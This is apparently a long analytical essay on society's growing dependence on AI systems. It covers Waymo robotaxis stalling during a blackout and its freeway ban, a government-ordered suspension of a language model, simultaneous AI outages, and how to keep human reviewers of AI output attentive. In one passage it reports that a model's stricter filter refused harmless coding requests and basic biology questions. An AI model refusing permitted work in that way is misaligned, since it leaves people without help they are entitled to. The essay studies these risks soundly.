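More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals, while Waymo told KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) that its roadside staff and tow trucks made 62. The more important disagreement is over how many cars emergency workers moved. Waymo knows of two, but the city documented at least four incidents and believes it missed others because its staff had more urgent work than keeping records.

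### Why the queue grew

Seventy agents can be plenty for 3,000 cars on one day and far too few on another. Suppose each car asks for help once an hour on average, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. These figures are invented, but the numbers of agents and cars are not. The cars would make 50 requests a minute and the agents could handle 140, so the agents would be busy about a third of the time.

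As long as the cars run into trouble independently, the total is also predictable. It would nearly always be between 30 and 70 a minute, and would practically never reach 140 by chance. A manager who saw months of such records could reasonably conclude that the company had too many agents.

Then the power fails and 700 cars request help at the same moment. The last car waits five minutes at its junction while the agents clear the requests. To cut that wait to one minute, the company would need 350 agents, who would be busy only 7% of the time on an ordinary day. Few companies would pay for that. Average demand is a poor guide here because the cars' problems are related, and a blackout leaves hundreds of them needing help for the same reason.

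A real blackout also lasts long enough for cars to need help more than once. If each of the 700 cars reaches another dark signal after four minutes of driving and requests help again, while the other 2,300 carry on as usual, the queue levels off with each of the 700 waiting almost three minutes at every dark signal. Nearly 300 of them are then stopped at any time. The queue stops growing only because waiting cars can't send new requests.

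The actual events were less extreme in some ways, which makes the backlog harder to explain. Spread over eleven hours, 7,000 crossings come to about 11 a minute. Seventy agents could easily have handled that at 30 seconds each, even if every car had asked for help every time. The requests must have been bunched together, taken much longer than 30 seconds, or gone to only some of the agents. (Waymo may also have had fewer than 70 on duty in December.) Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests another possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He says robotaxi companies often have inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests once there are too many, which can cause spiralling delays worse than the shortage of agents alone would. He also noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents freed them would have mattered.

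Sharing one pool of agents among all cities helps in a local emergency, because agents who normally help cars in Phoenix can help cars in San Francisco instead. It would help much less if, for example, a faulty software update caused problems in every city at once.

### A safeguard that did not scale

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Waiting half a minute for a second opinion is sensible for one car but becomes a hazard when hundreds of cars do it together. Waymo therefore had a safety debt that grew with every car it added, although the fix was apparently modest, since the company began rolling out a software remedy within days.

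Stopping is also a weaker fallback for a car than it looks, because a stopped car can block the road. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the agents. In the blackout, though, the cars were apparently still in contact and waiting for an answer, in some cases at the junction itself. Smith says a system that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't count as fully able to manage without a person. One remedy would be a time limit, after which the software treats a late answer as a lost connection and moves the car out of the way.

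The blackout also strained the other fallbacks. It hit Waymo's depots as well as the traffic lights. It raised emergency calls to the city by about 40% and calls to the fire department by 58%, so the people who ended up moving robotaxis were having one of their busiest days. An emergency plan that treats agents, depots and firefighters as independent safeguards is vulnerable to a common-cause failure.

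Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" and told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as cars started having trouble. Waymo explained at a later hearing that it had wanted riders to reach their destinations, and that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Suspending the service doesn't clear the streets immediately, because cars still have to get past dark signals to reach a depot or a parking place. This delay may be why so many reports came in after 5:55 pm, and it is a good reason to suspend early.

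### What Waymo and officials did next

Waymo now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer questions. This seems better than hiring hundreds of agents to wait for a rare event. But the cars will also cross more dark junctions without a person's confirmation, and Waymo has not published a comparison of how safe the crossings are with and without that confirmation.

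City supervisors questioned Waymo on 2 March 2026. The company apologized and took responsibility for its poor communication. It said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but would not give numbers or say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. It also would not commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" notices directly into its software. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED that Waymo's support system was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. Since July 2026, state law has required robotaxi companies to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds. Waymo's hotline took much longer than that during the blackout.

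Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote assistance, and none would disclose how often people intervene. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not very informative, because the software resolves most of them itself. That is a fair point, but it is a reason to publish a better measure, such as the largest number of cars waiting for an answer at once during the year and how long they waited. Markey asked federal regulators to investigate and said he was working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, had already called for regulation of remote assistance in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

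Later incidents suggest that fixing the response to blackouts did not solve the wider problem. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, heavy traffic stranded dozens of Waymos in San Francisco's Presidio district. Some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026), and the mayor contacted the state about the incident (Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Neither event seems to have been as disruptive as the blackout, but each put many cars in the same difficulty at once, and marking a blackout on a map would not have helped.

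### The freeway ban

Remote assistance has the opposite weakness when the software makes a mistake without registering uncertainty. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymos had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had apparently tried to get around highway patrol officers holding back traffic, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

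Waymo had already tried to correct this by recalling thousands of cars earlier in the year, after some had driven past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). According to the federal recall notice, at least eight more incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November (cited in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo updated its software on 6 November, and the three cars entered the closure on Highway 101 a few days later.

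Officially, the fault was that the cars were "improperly recognizing" closed lanes. If a car does not recognize a closure, there is nothing to trigger a request for help with it. Published accounts do not mention whether any of these cars contacted an agent, but if none did, more agents would have made no difference.

Waymo said the incidents on Highway 101 caused no injuries or collisions. It paused all freeway driving, which affected the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November it filed two recalls covering all 4,488 vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. Waymo had reportedly installed an update for the problem with police directions but was still developing one for the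 problem with closed lanes (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). California will keep its restriction until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The cars still drive on city streets.

### Fewer crashes, but a new kind of exposure

Waymo still has a very good crash record. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company has also published reductions of 90% for serious-injury crashes over its first 127 million miles, and 88% for such crashes in San Francisco. Those figures cover more severe crashes, so the 82% doesn't mean that its record has got worse.

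Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers it chose for comparison. But a modest bias could not explain a difference this large. The difference would disappear only if Waymo had overestimated the human crash rate more than fivefold.

The crash record is compatible with what happened in the blackout because crash comparisons count collisions per mile, and nearly all miles are driven on ordinary days. If a patient waits 40 minutes longer for an ambulance, the comparison doesn't include that harm because there was no collision. Even a disastrous day would hardly change the average if the harm came from blocked streets. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that similarly concluded that robotaxis may reduce many of the risks of human driving while creating new problems for emergency services.

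The benefits could still outweigh the new risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city's robotaxis prevent 100 injuries a year, but once in 50 years an earthquake leaves them blocking the streets and 1,000 people are harmed because help arrives late. That averages 20 people a year, so the city is better off with the robotaxis. It would be even better off if the company could clear the streets in an emergency, but crash statistics wouldn't show the difference until the earthquake came. This is why San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them.

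Waymo has limited reason to pay for such plans on its own. In the blackout it lost some fares and goodwill. Most of the remaining burden fell on people who had not chosen to use its service, including the ambulance patient, bus passengers, and the dispatchers and firefighters who had to deal with the cars. Smith says that emergency workers in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" robotaxis. The city has little power to change this because the state regulates the companies.

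San Francisco can still fall back on human drivers. During the blackout, a resident named Tyler Cervini needed to get to the airport, but his train station had no service. Five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his home, so he took an Uber, whose driver swerved between them to pick him up. If robotaxis eventually replace most of those drivers, the city will lose people who can improvise in a blackout. Smith notes that a federal advisory committee, since disbanded, recommended in 2024 that planners study how losing such skill and labour would affect evacuations.

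## When the AI fails or is withdrawn

During the San Francisco blackout, people could still find a human driver. An organization that has rebuilt its work around a language model may find it harder to replace the model at short notice. In June 2026 a government order cut off all users of two of the most capable models for almost three weeks, and in September three rival AI services failed on the same morning.

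### The June withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US export-control order at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, barring foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer, was running a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute. The script got its last reply shortly before 9:59 pm.

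The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same software flaws, but it still trained a stricter filter. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Most customers had used Fable 5 for three days when they lost it, and they could go back to the previous model. Willison's test ended with an error message that named Claude Opus 4.8 as the replacement. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in its coding assistant, Copilot, but kept the other Claude models. Few organizations could have reorganized much work around Fable 5 in that time, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if a long-established model disappeared.

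Security teams had more to lose. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that they had been using Mythos models to look for vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that more than a hundred technology executives asked the government to lift the ban. Cisco and the security firm Dragos still had an older preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access, according to heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. On 26 June the government let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, but not yet Fable 5 (letter quoted in Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026).

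Fable 5 behaved somewhat differently when it returned. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter blocked more harmless requests during routine coding, which then went to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also complained that the model refused basic biology questions. A company that had tested Fable 5 in June therefore could not assume that its results still held in July. Such changes can also happen without an interruption in service. Fortune (2026) reports that developers had complained earlier in the year about unannounced changes that they said made Anthropic's coding tool worse.

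### Why changing models takes more than a new name

Switching models is sometimes easy. When Fable 5 produced errors for several hours on 16 July, Copilot users could avoid them by choosing another model, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026). Customers also have to switch regularly because suppliers retire old models. On 31 July, GitHub (2026) announced that most Copilot users would lose six models on 1 September and suggested a replacement for each. Those users had a month to prepare, much longer than the few hours at most that Fable 5's users had.

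They need the time because the rest of the workflow fits the old model. Somebody has adjusted the prompts until that model gives usable answers, and another model may respond differently to the same prompts. If it formats its output differently, the program that processes the output may fail. The organization's tests probably concentrate on the old model's mistakes, and its reviewers have learned where to look for them.

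In a hypothetical example, two models each make 50 errors in 1,000 reports. The old one mostly gets figures wrong, while the new one mostly leaves out important facts. The reviewers are used to the old model, so they catch 90% of wrong figures but only 30% of omissions.

| | Wrong figures | Omissions | Errors found | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 10 | 39 | 11 |
| New model | 10 | 40 | 21 | 29 |

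Although the models are equally accurate, the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 78% to 42%, so about 2.6 times as many get through. The reviewers can adapt, but only after someone discovers which errors they are missing.

Testing a replacement properly is slow and may take hundreds of checked drafts, as in Lijo's model, so an organization can do it in advance but not on the evening its AI model is withdrawn. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that companies should consider whether customer commitments, data restrictions or industry rules require a review before they reroute work to another model. They also have to find every internal tool that uses the old model, including any set to adopt the latest model automatically.

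Some large companies had already spread their risk. Executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software firm ChapsVision told Reuters that their companies used a mix of American, Chinese and European models (Marchandon, in *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*). But they may not have a tested replacement for each task. A company that uses one model for customer service and another for coding has two suppliers, but it may have no fallback for either job.

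### Three services fail on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages. The times below are Eastern and come from Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap*.

| Service | Start | End | Company's explanation |
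|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9:26 am | 12:23 pm | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 9:30 am | Shortly after 1 pm | None |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 10:43 am | 12:55 pm | A routing error |

OpenAI gave WIRED its explanation and said it had put a solution in place by about 11:17 am. The three services therefore probably had serious problems at the same time for only about half an hour, although some problems lasted longer. Users also complained about Google's Gemini that morning, but Google did not confirm an incident.

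The outages affected coding agents and other companies' software as well as the chatbots. *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that developers who relied on a coding agent could not simply switch to the obvious alternatives. Some Codex users also had to reconnect their mobile devices afterwards. Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of how much work was lost.

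No one has established a shared cause for the outages. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the network company Cloudflare reported no broad failure at the time that would explain them. Info-Tech Research Group concluded that the evidence pointed to separate outages that overlapped, though it noted that later reports could change this. The outages may still have had a shared cause that no status page recorded, but their timing does not demonstrate one. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's largest disruptions often followed model updates or surges in demand. Both are presumably more common during working hours, so services can fail on the same morning for separate reasons.

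### How much a second supplier helps

*ChatGPT and Claude downtime* (Zahn, 2026) reports 8 hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude over 90 days, or about 0.4% and 0.6% of the time. Suppose a company has two suppliers that are each down 0.5% of the time, which is about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at once 0.5% of 0.5% of the time, or 13 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from causes that affect both, these shared outages total 4.4 hours a year, and chance overlaps add about 11 minutes.

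| Suppliers | All down together each year, if independent | If a tenth of downtime is common to all |
|---|---|---|
| One | 44 hours | 44 hours |
| Two | 13 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| Three | 4 seconds | 4.4 hours |

A second supplier is valuable in both cases, but a third adds almost nothing if the shared cause remains. Once it has two suppliers, the company should look for a fallback without the same weakness.

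The figure of a tenth is invented, and outsiders can't easily measure the true one. But shared causes do exist. A Cloudflare failure in November 2025 disrupted ChatGPT and many other online services. Ookla, which measures internet performance, attributed a significant portion of AI downtime in early 2026 to cloud infrastructure. Failures could also spread if the users of a broken service all moved to its rivals at once and overloaded them. There is no evidence that this happened in September.

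The calculation also leaves out rare but long interruptions such as the one in June. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than 18 days, about 5% of a year, or ten times the annual downtime assumed above. Any customer who had named Mythos 5 as the fallback for Fable 5 would have lost both to the same order. An order can also cover all of a supplier's models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recalls that in February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using any of Anthropic's models. A European company with two American suppliers has some protection against a technical fault at one of them, but less against a decision by the US government.

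Cornelißen recommends a fallback that runs on different infrastructure, has already been tried and can take over without code changes. The most independent choice is a model on the company's own hardware, which nobody can switch off remotely. It doesn't have to be the best model available, as long as it can do the tasks that cannot wait. It would still need its own tests and reviewers who know its typical errors.

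### Four days without a language model

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users of language models in South Korea to go without them for four consecutive working days. They analysed results from ten people, including six university students, a junior developer and an English teacher. Whenever participants felt the urge to use a model, they recorded what they wanted it for and how they would manage without it. Together they made 200 entries. They also wrote a reflection at the end of each day and gave an interview afterwards.

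Some participants coped by putting tasks off until the study ended, and others accepted lower quality. One graduate student, who usually had ChatGPT revise English emails to a professor, decided that the emails didn't have to be perfect. Participants often underestimated how long work would take without AI, and the English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. Several were reluctant to ask colleagues for help because they thought it would be a burden, though some who did ask found people more helpful than the AI.

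Participants also understood their work better when they had to construct the reasoning themselves, and they felt more ownership of the result. But all ten thought using language models had hindered their skills. The developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". An undergraduate who had only ever done coding tasks with ChatGPT said she wouldn't have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week.

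Oh and colleagues interpret these difficulties as signs that people had reorganized their work around AI, not as proof of lost skill. This seems right, because the researchers did not test anyone's skill or measure the quality of the work. They had no comparison group and deliberately chose people who depended heavily on AI. But participants had volunteered, knew when the AI would return and could avoid a particularly busy week, so a real withdrawal might be harder. Postponing work is a reasonable response to a three-hour outage like the one in September, but it would work much less well if the outage lasted three weeks.

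### Companies that wanted their staff back

The human fallback also requires enough people. If an AI handles two thirds of a company's customer chats and then fails, the remaining staff receive three times as many chats. This could overwhelm them, as the blackout overwhelmed Waymo's remote agents. The staff may still be good at the job, as the agents in *Generative AI at Work* were during outages, but there may be too few of them to answer every chat.

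The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of customer-service chats in its first month. It said this was equal to the work of 700 full-time agents and that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human.

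Klarna's figure of 700 was an estimate of how many people's work the AI assistant did, not a count of dismissed employees, and outside contractors did much of its customer service. The evidence therefore doesn't support the many accounts that say Klarna fired 700 people and had to hire them back. Klarna also kept the assistant and later said it was doing the work of more than 800 agents. The renewed hiring and Siemiatkowski's admission are on record, but Klarna has not published data showing how far quality fell or whether the AI caused it.

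Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course faster. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologized, acknowledged that the jobs had not been redundant and let the affected staff keep them.

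The bank admitted that it misjudged its staffing needs. It is less clear whether the bot performed badly. The union had jobs to protect and the bank had a decision to defend, and no one appears to have independently checked either side's call figures. Calls could also have risen for reasons unrelated to the bot.

Both cases help show how reversible such cuts are, although neither company changed course because its AI suddenly became unavailable. The Australian bank corrected its mistake within weeks, while the people who knew the work were still there. Klarna had to recruit more than a year after it announced the AI's success. A company that discovers the problem during an outage has no time to recruit anyone. Two well-known reversals are also weak evidence of how often companies reverse such cuts, since a company that replaces staff successfully is less likely to make the news.

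### What the EU asks of banks

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. The act covers digital services in general, so a bank that uses a language model from an outside supplier will usually have to consider it. The strictest requirements are for services that support "critical or important functions", such as payments, so a bank that uses AI to draft advertisements has less to prepare than one that uses it to decide which payments to block.

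For critical services, the bank needs an exit strategy in case the supplier fails, the service deteriorates or the contract ends. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house without disrupting its business. The bank must document these plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. The contract must also require the supplier to continue the service during a transition period. Before signing, the bank must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already depends too much on that company.

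These rules, especially the requirement to test the plan, address several of the problems above. But a contractual transition period helps little when a government forbids the supplier to continue. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) notes that most contracts with AI providers let the provider suspend service to comply with regulations. The Act separately requires contingency measures to keep the business running, and in a case like June's these would matter more than an orderly exit.

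A bank could also have a good plan for its data and software while its staff lose the ability to do the work without AI. If the plan has analysts review suspicious payments by hand, a useful test would have them do so for a day at the normal volume. Successfully moving the data to a second supplier would not show whether the analysts can do these reviews.

### When dependence becomes a safety matter

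Organizations commonly depend on suppliers they cannot easily replace. Few companies generate their own electricity, and many would struggle without their email provider. Kerner (2026) reported in *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack* that some businesses fell back on the phone when Microsoft's services failed in November 2026. An AI supplier that is occasionally unavailable may be no worse than these other suppliers.

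Depending on AI can also be well worth the disruption when it fails. Suppose an office has 100 people who each work 2,000 hours a year, and an AI saves a tenth of that time, or 20,000 hours. If the AI is down for 0.5% of working hours and everyone sits idle until it returns, the office loses 1,000 hours but is still 19,000 hours better off. Cornelißen thinks that a three-hour outage doesn't justify rebuilding a company's systems. Marc Warner, head of the British AI company Faculty, considers complete technological independence for Europe prohibitively expensive (Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*). He recommends reducing the most critical dependencies while alternatives mature.

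This reasoning works when the organization bears most of the loss and the work can wait. Dependence becomes a safety problem when a delay or a hurried substitute could injure people or cause them serious losses. A marketing department can postpone a brochure, but if a hospital uses AI to decide which scans a doctor reads first, an outage could delay treatment for someone having a stroke. If the hospital has told regulators that staff can take over and they no longer can, it has a safety debt, and patients bear the risk. The hospital may be tempted to switch to an untested model instead, which could do more harm than the outage.

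Dependence can also make it harder to withdraw an AI that really is dangerous. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the June order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal, and therefore as a reason for more European autonomy. Yet governments may sometimes have good grounds to remove a model quickly. Anthropic objected to the order but said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process. The government could switch off Fable 5 in June with fairly little disruption because people had used it for only three days and still had its predecessor. If hospitals and banks had relied on a model for years and laid off the people who used to do its work, withdrawing it could cause so much harm that a government might leave it running even though it was dangerous.

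## Tests, incentives and rules for human checking

A bank that has prepared for an AI outage still relies on its reviewers to catch the AI's errors on ordinary days, and it may not know how many they catch. It could test the reviewers and, if the results were poor, change how they are paid or how their work is arranged. Lawmakers have mostly taken a simpler approach and required that a person oversee the AI.

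### Why a failing check is hard to see

When a reviewer catches an error, the correction usually leaves a record, but a missed error looks like a correct answer until it causes trouble. Counting corrections therefore doesn't show how many errors the reviewer missed, as in the worked example at the start.

Some missed errors surface only later, as interval cancers do, and others may never surface, as when a customer who is wrongly denied a refund gives up. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) note in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* that public incident databases contain only harms that somebody observed, reported and made public. They therefore had an AI model imagine what could go wrong when AI agents take part in 2,078 job tasks. About a fifth of the scenarios involved people losing skills or the ability to oversee the AI. This shows that the risk is easy to imagine, but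 it doesn't measure how often it occurs.

People who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, according to a mathematical analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan cited in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026). Qi and Wang model a worker with limited time who chooses between taking more care over each project and finishing more of them. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI improves the combined result. A worker who overrates the AI reduces their effort too much, and over some range a better AI then makes the result worse. Underrating the AI only slows the improvement, so overrating it is more dangerous.

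### Paying people to look for rare errors

Even a reviewer who knows the AI's exact error rate may have little reason to look for errors. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalizes Bastani and Cachon's model.

The AI is wrong with probability p. A reviewer can pass its answer on without checking, or check it at a personal cost of c and catch an error with probability q. The employer cannot see whether the reviewer checks, so it pays an amount R for each correct result. Checking makes a difference only when the AI is wrong, so it raises the chance of payment by p × q. The reviewer therefore checks only if R × p × q is at least c, so R must be at least c/(pq). If the AI's error rate falls to a tenth of its previous level, the minimum payment needed rises tenfold.

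Suppose a careful check takes $2 worth of the reviewer's effort and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error costs the employer $2,000.

| AI error rate | Minimum pay per correct item | Value of the check to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 | $80 |
| 1% | $250 | $16 |
| 0.1% | $2,500 | $1.60 |

At a 5% error rate, the employer gains by paying for checks. At 1%, a check is worth eight times the effort it takes, but the employer would lose money by paying for it this way. The pay is so high because nearly all of it rewards the reviewer for answers that the AI got right anyway. At 0.1%, a check isn't worth even the reviewer's effort.

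According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, employers may delay better AI, accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* also includes a formal model in which a more accurate algorithm can be a worse partner for people than a less accurate one.

These conclusions assume that the reviewer cares only about money and effort, knows the AI's error rate and cannot tell which answers are likely to be wrong. They also assume that the employer cannot fine the reviewer and pays only according to whether results are correct. Yin and colleagues prove that more complicated rules based on correctness don't solve the problem, although the minimum they derive for those rules grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p.

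Their proofs do not cover a bonus for each error found. At an error rate of 1%, a bonus of $250 per error would give the reviewer the same incentive but cost the employer only $2 per item on average, because the reviewer would earn it once in 125 items. However, such a rare bonus may not motivate people who want a steady income, and it tempts reviewers to dispute correct answers.

Real reviewers have other reasons to be careful, such as concern for patients or fear of losing a licence. According to the Wharton summary, professional norms alone are not enough when AI rarely fails. But the Swedish radiologists in MASAI found more cancers with AI than without it, though they presumably got no bonus for each one. The model gives reason to expect pressure on reviewers' effort, but it should not be read as a forecast of their pay.

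### How skilled will the reviewers be?

Employers also choose how much their reviewers need to know. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) find that whether employers hire less skilled people as AI improves depends on what the AI does. In their model, workers handle routine problems and pass harder ones to experts. The AI sometimes gives wrong answers that only someone who knows the subject can recognize.

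If the AI assists workers, the firm can hire people who know less. The same happens if the AI assists the experts or answers questions in their place, because help becomes cheaper. But if the AI does the workers' tasks and the workers check its output, the firm hires fewer people, who know more, because they have to spot errors without constantly asking an expert.

The second case is the closest to the review steps in software and breast screening, so the model gives some reason to expect that firms will want capable reviewers. But they may not find them, because a firm that hires only beginners who already know a lot depends on someone else having trained them. Xu and colleagues also find that the number of workers per expert first falls and then rises as AI improves. A firm that cuts its senior staff early may therefore lose them when it needs them most. This is all theory, though Xu and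 colleagues note that recent falls in junior employment have been concentrated where AI mainly automates tasks.

### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to slip known errors into the work and count how many the reviewer finds. Airport security does this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

Yin and colleagues show that planted errors could also solve the problem of pay. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer in a small, random share of cases and pays the reviewer a bonus for correcting it. Using the figures above, if 2% of items had planted errors, the bonus would have to be $125. This would cost $2 per item on average, however rare the AI's own errors became. The reviewer cannot tell which errors are planted, so they have to look for all of them.

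A small number of planted errors can reveal a large fall in a reviewer's catch rate. Ten would usually be enough to detect a fall from 80% to 20%. With 50, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points if the true catch rate is 80%. If 2% of items contain planted errors, a reviewer who handles 100 items a day would encounter 50 planted errors in five weeks.

The method fails if reviewers learn to recognize the planted errors. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's real output slightly or reusing mistakes that people have already corrected. Reused mistakes are more realistic, but they may not resemble those of a new model. A high score then shows only that reviewers catch errors their employer already knows about. Someone also has to remove every planted error that the reviewer misses, or the test could harm a customer or patient. Bainbridge warned that artificial failures teach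 operators to distrust the system, which could lead them to reject correct answers.

Experiments support using planted errors to measure performance. The British mammography test, for instance, used cancers that the AI had missed to show how much the AI affected readers. The claim that planted errors also keep reviewers attentive in daily work is based here on a mathematical proof, which is a good reason to test the claim in a trial.

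### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own, a tendency called anchoring. The obvious remedy is to have them record their own judgement first. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) calls such measures "cognitive forcing functions", deliberate obstacles that encourage people to think critically about the AI's output, and cites 2021 work on them by Buçinca and colleagues.

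MASAI used a version of this rule by requiring radiologists to look at each mammogram before seeing the AI's marks. The trial supports the workflow as a whole, but it did not compare readers with and without the rule, so the rule's own contribution is unknown.

The extra time needed to decide before seeing the AI's answer depends on the task. A radiologist has to look at the image anyway, so deciding first adds little time. An analyst who had to write a brief before reading the AI's draft would save no time by using the AI. For long documents, a person could instead write down the three or four figures or conclusions they expect and compare them with the draft.

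People who give their own answer before seeing the AI's may answer carelessly because they know help is coming, or may hold on to a wrong answer. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Committing to an answer first might make this worse. But if an employer records the first answers and later learns the truth, it can see how well its staff would have done alone, without setting a separate test.

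### Scheduled work without AI

Outside aviation, the usual proposal is for people to regularly do some of the work themselves. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models how much they would need to do. Let h be the share of cases a person handles without decisive help from the AI, and π the AI's error rate. In the simplest version, people gain skill only from cases the AI would have got wrong, at a rate φ, and lose skill at a rate γ on the cases they leave to the AI. Their skill does not decline if φπh is at least γ(1 − h), so h must be at least γ/(φπ + γ).

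The share of cases that people must judge without decisive help from the AI rises as the AI gets better, because people learn from fewer cases. In the model's radiology example, radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten cases this way, which would remove most of the benefit of having AI.

That conclusion depends heavily on assuming that people learn nothing from the other cases. The table is based on an invented value, with φ twenty times γ, and on the assumption that cases the AI gets right teach people a tenth as much as cases it gets wrong.

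| AI error rate | Share without AI if only its failures teach | Share if other cases teach a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 26% |
| 1% | 83% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 33% |

*The Institutional Window* considers this possibility and shows that the required share still rises as long as ordinary cases teach less than failures, though in the last column it rises very little. A radiologist surely learns something from reading a normal mammogram, so a figure of nine in ten is probably far too high. Nobody appears to have measured the quantities needed to calculate a better one.

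The evidence that such practice works is also mixed. Doctors in both the Polish and the Japanese colonoscopy studies had plenty of it, but unaided detection fell only in Poland. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes the field evidence for lost skill as one contested study, a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings. It contrasts this with two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which students who used calculators became better at mathematics.

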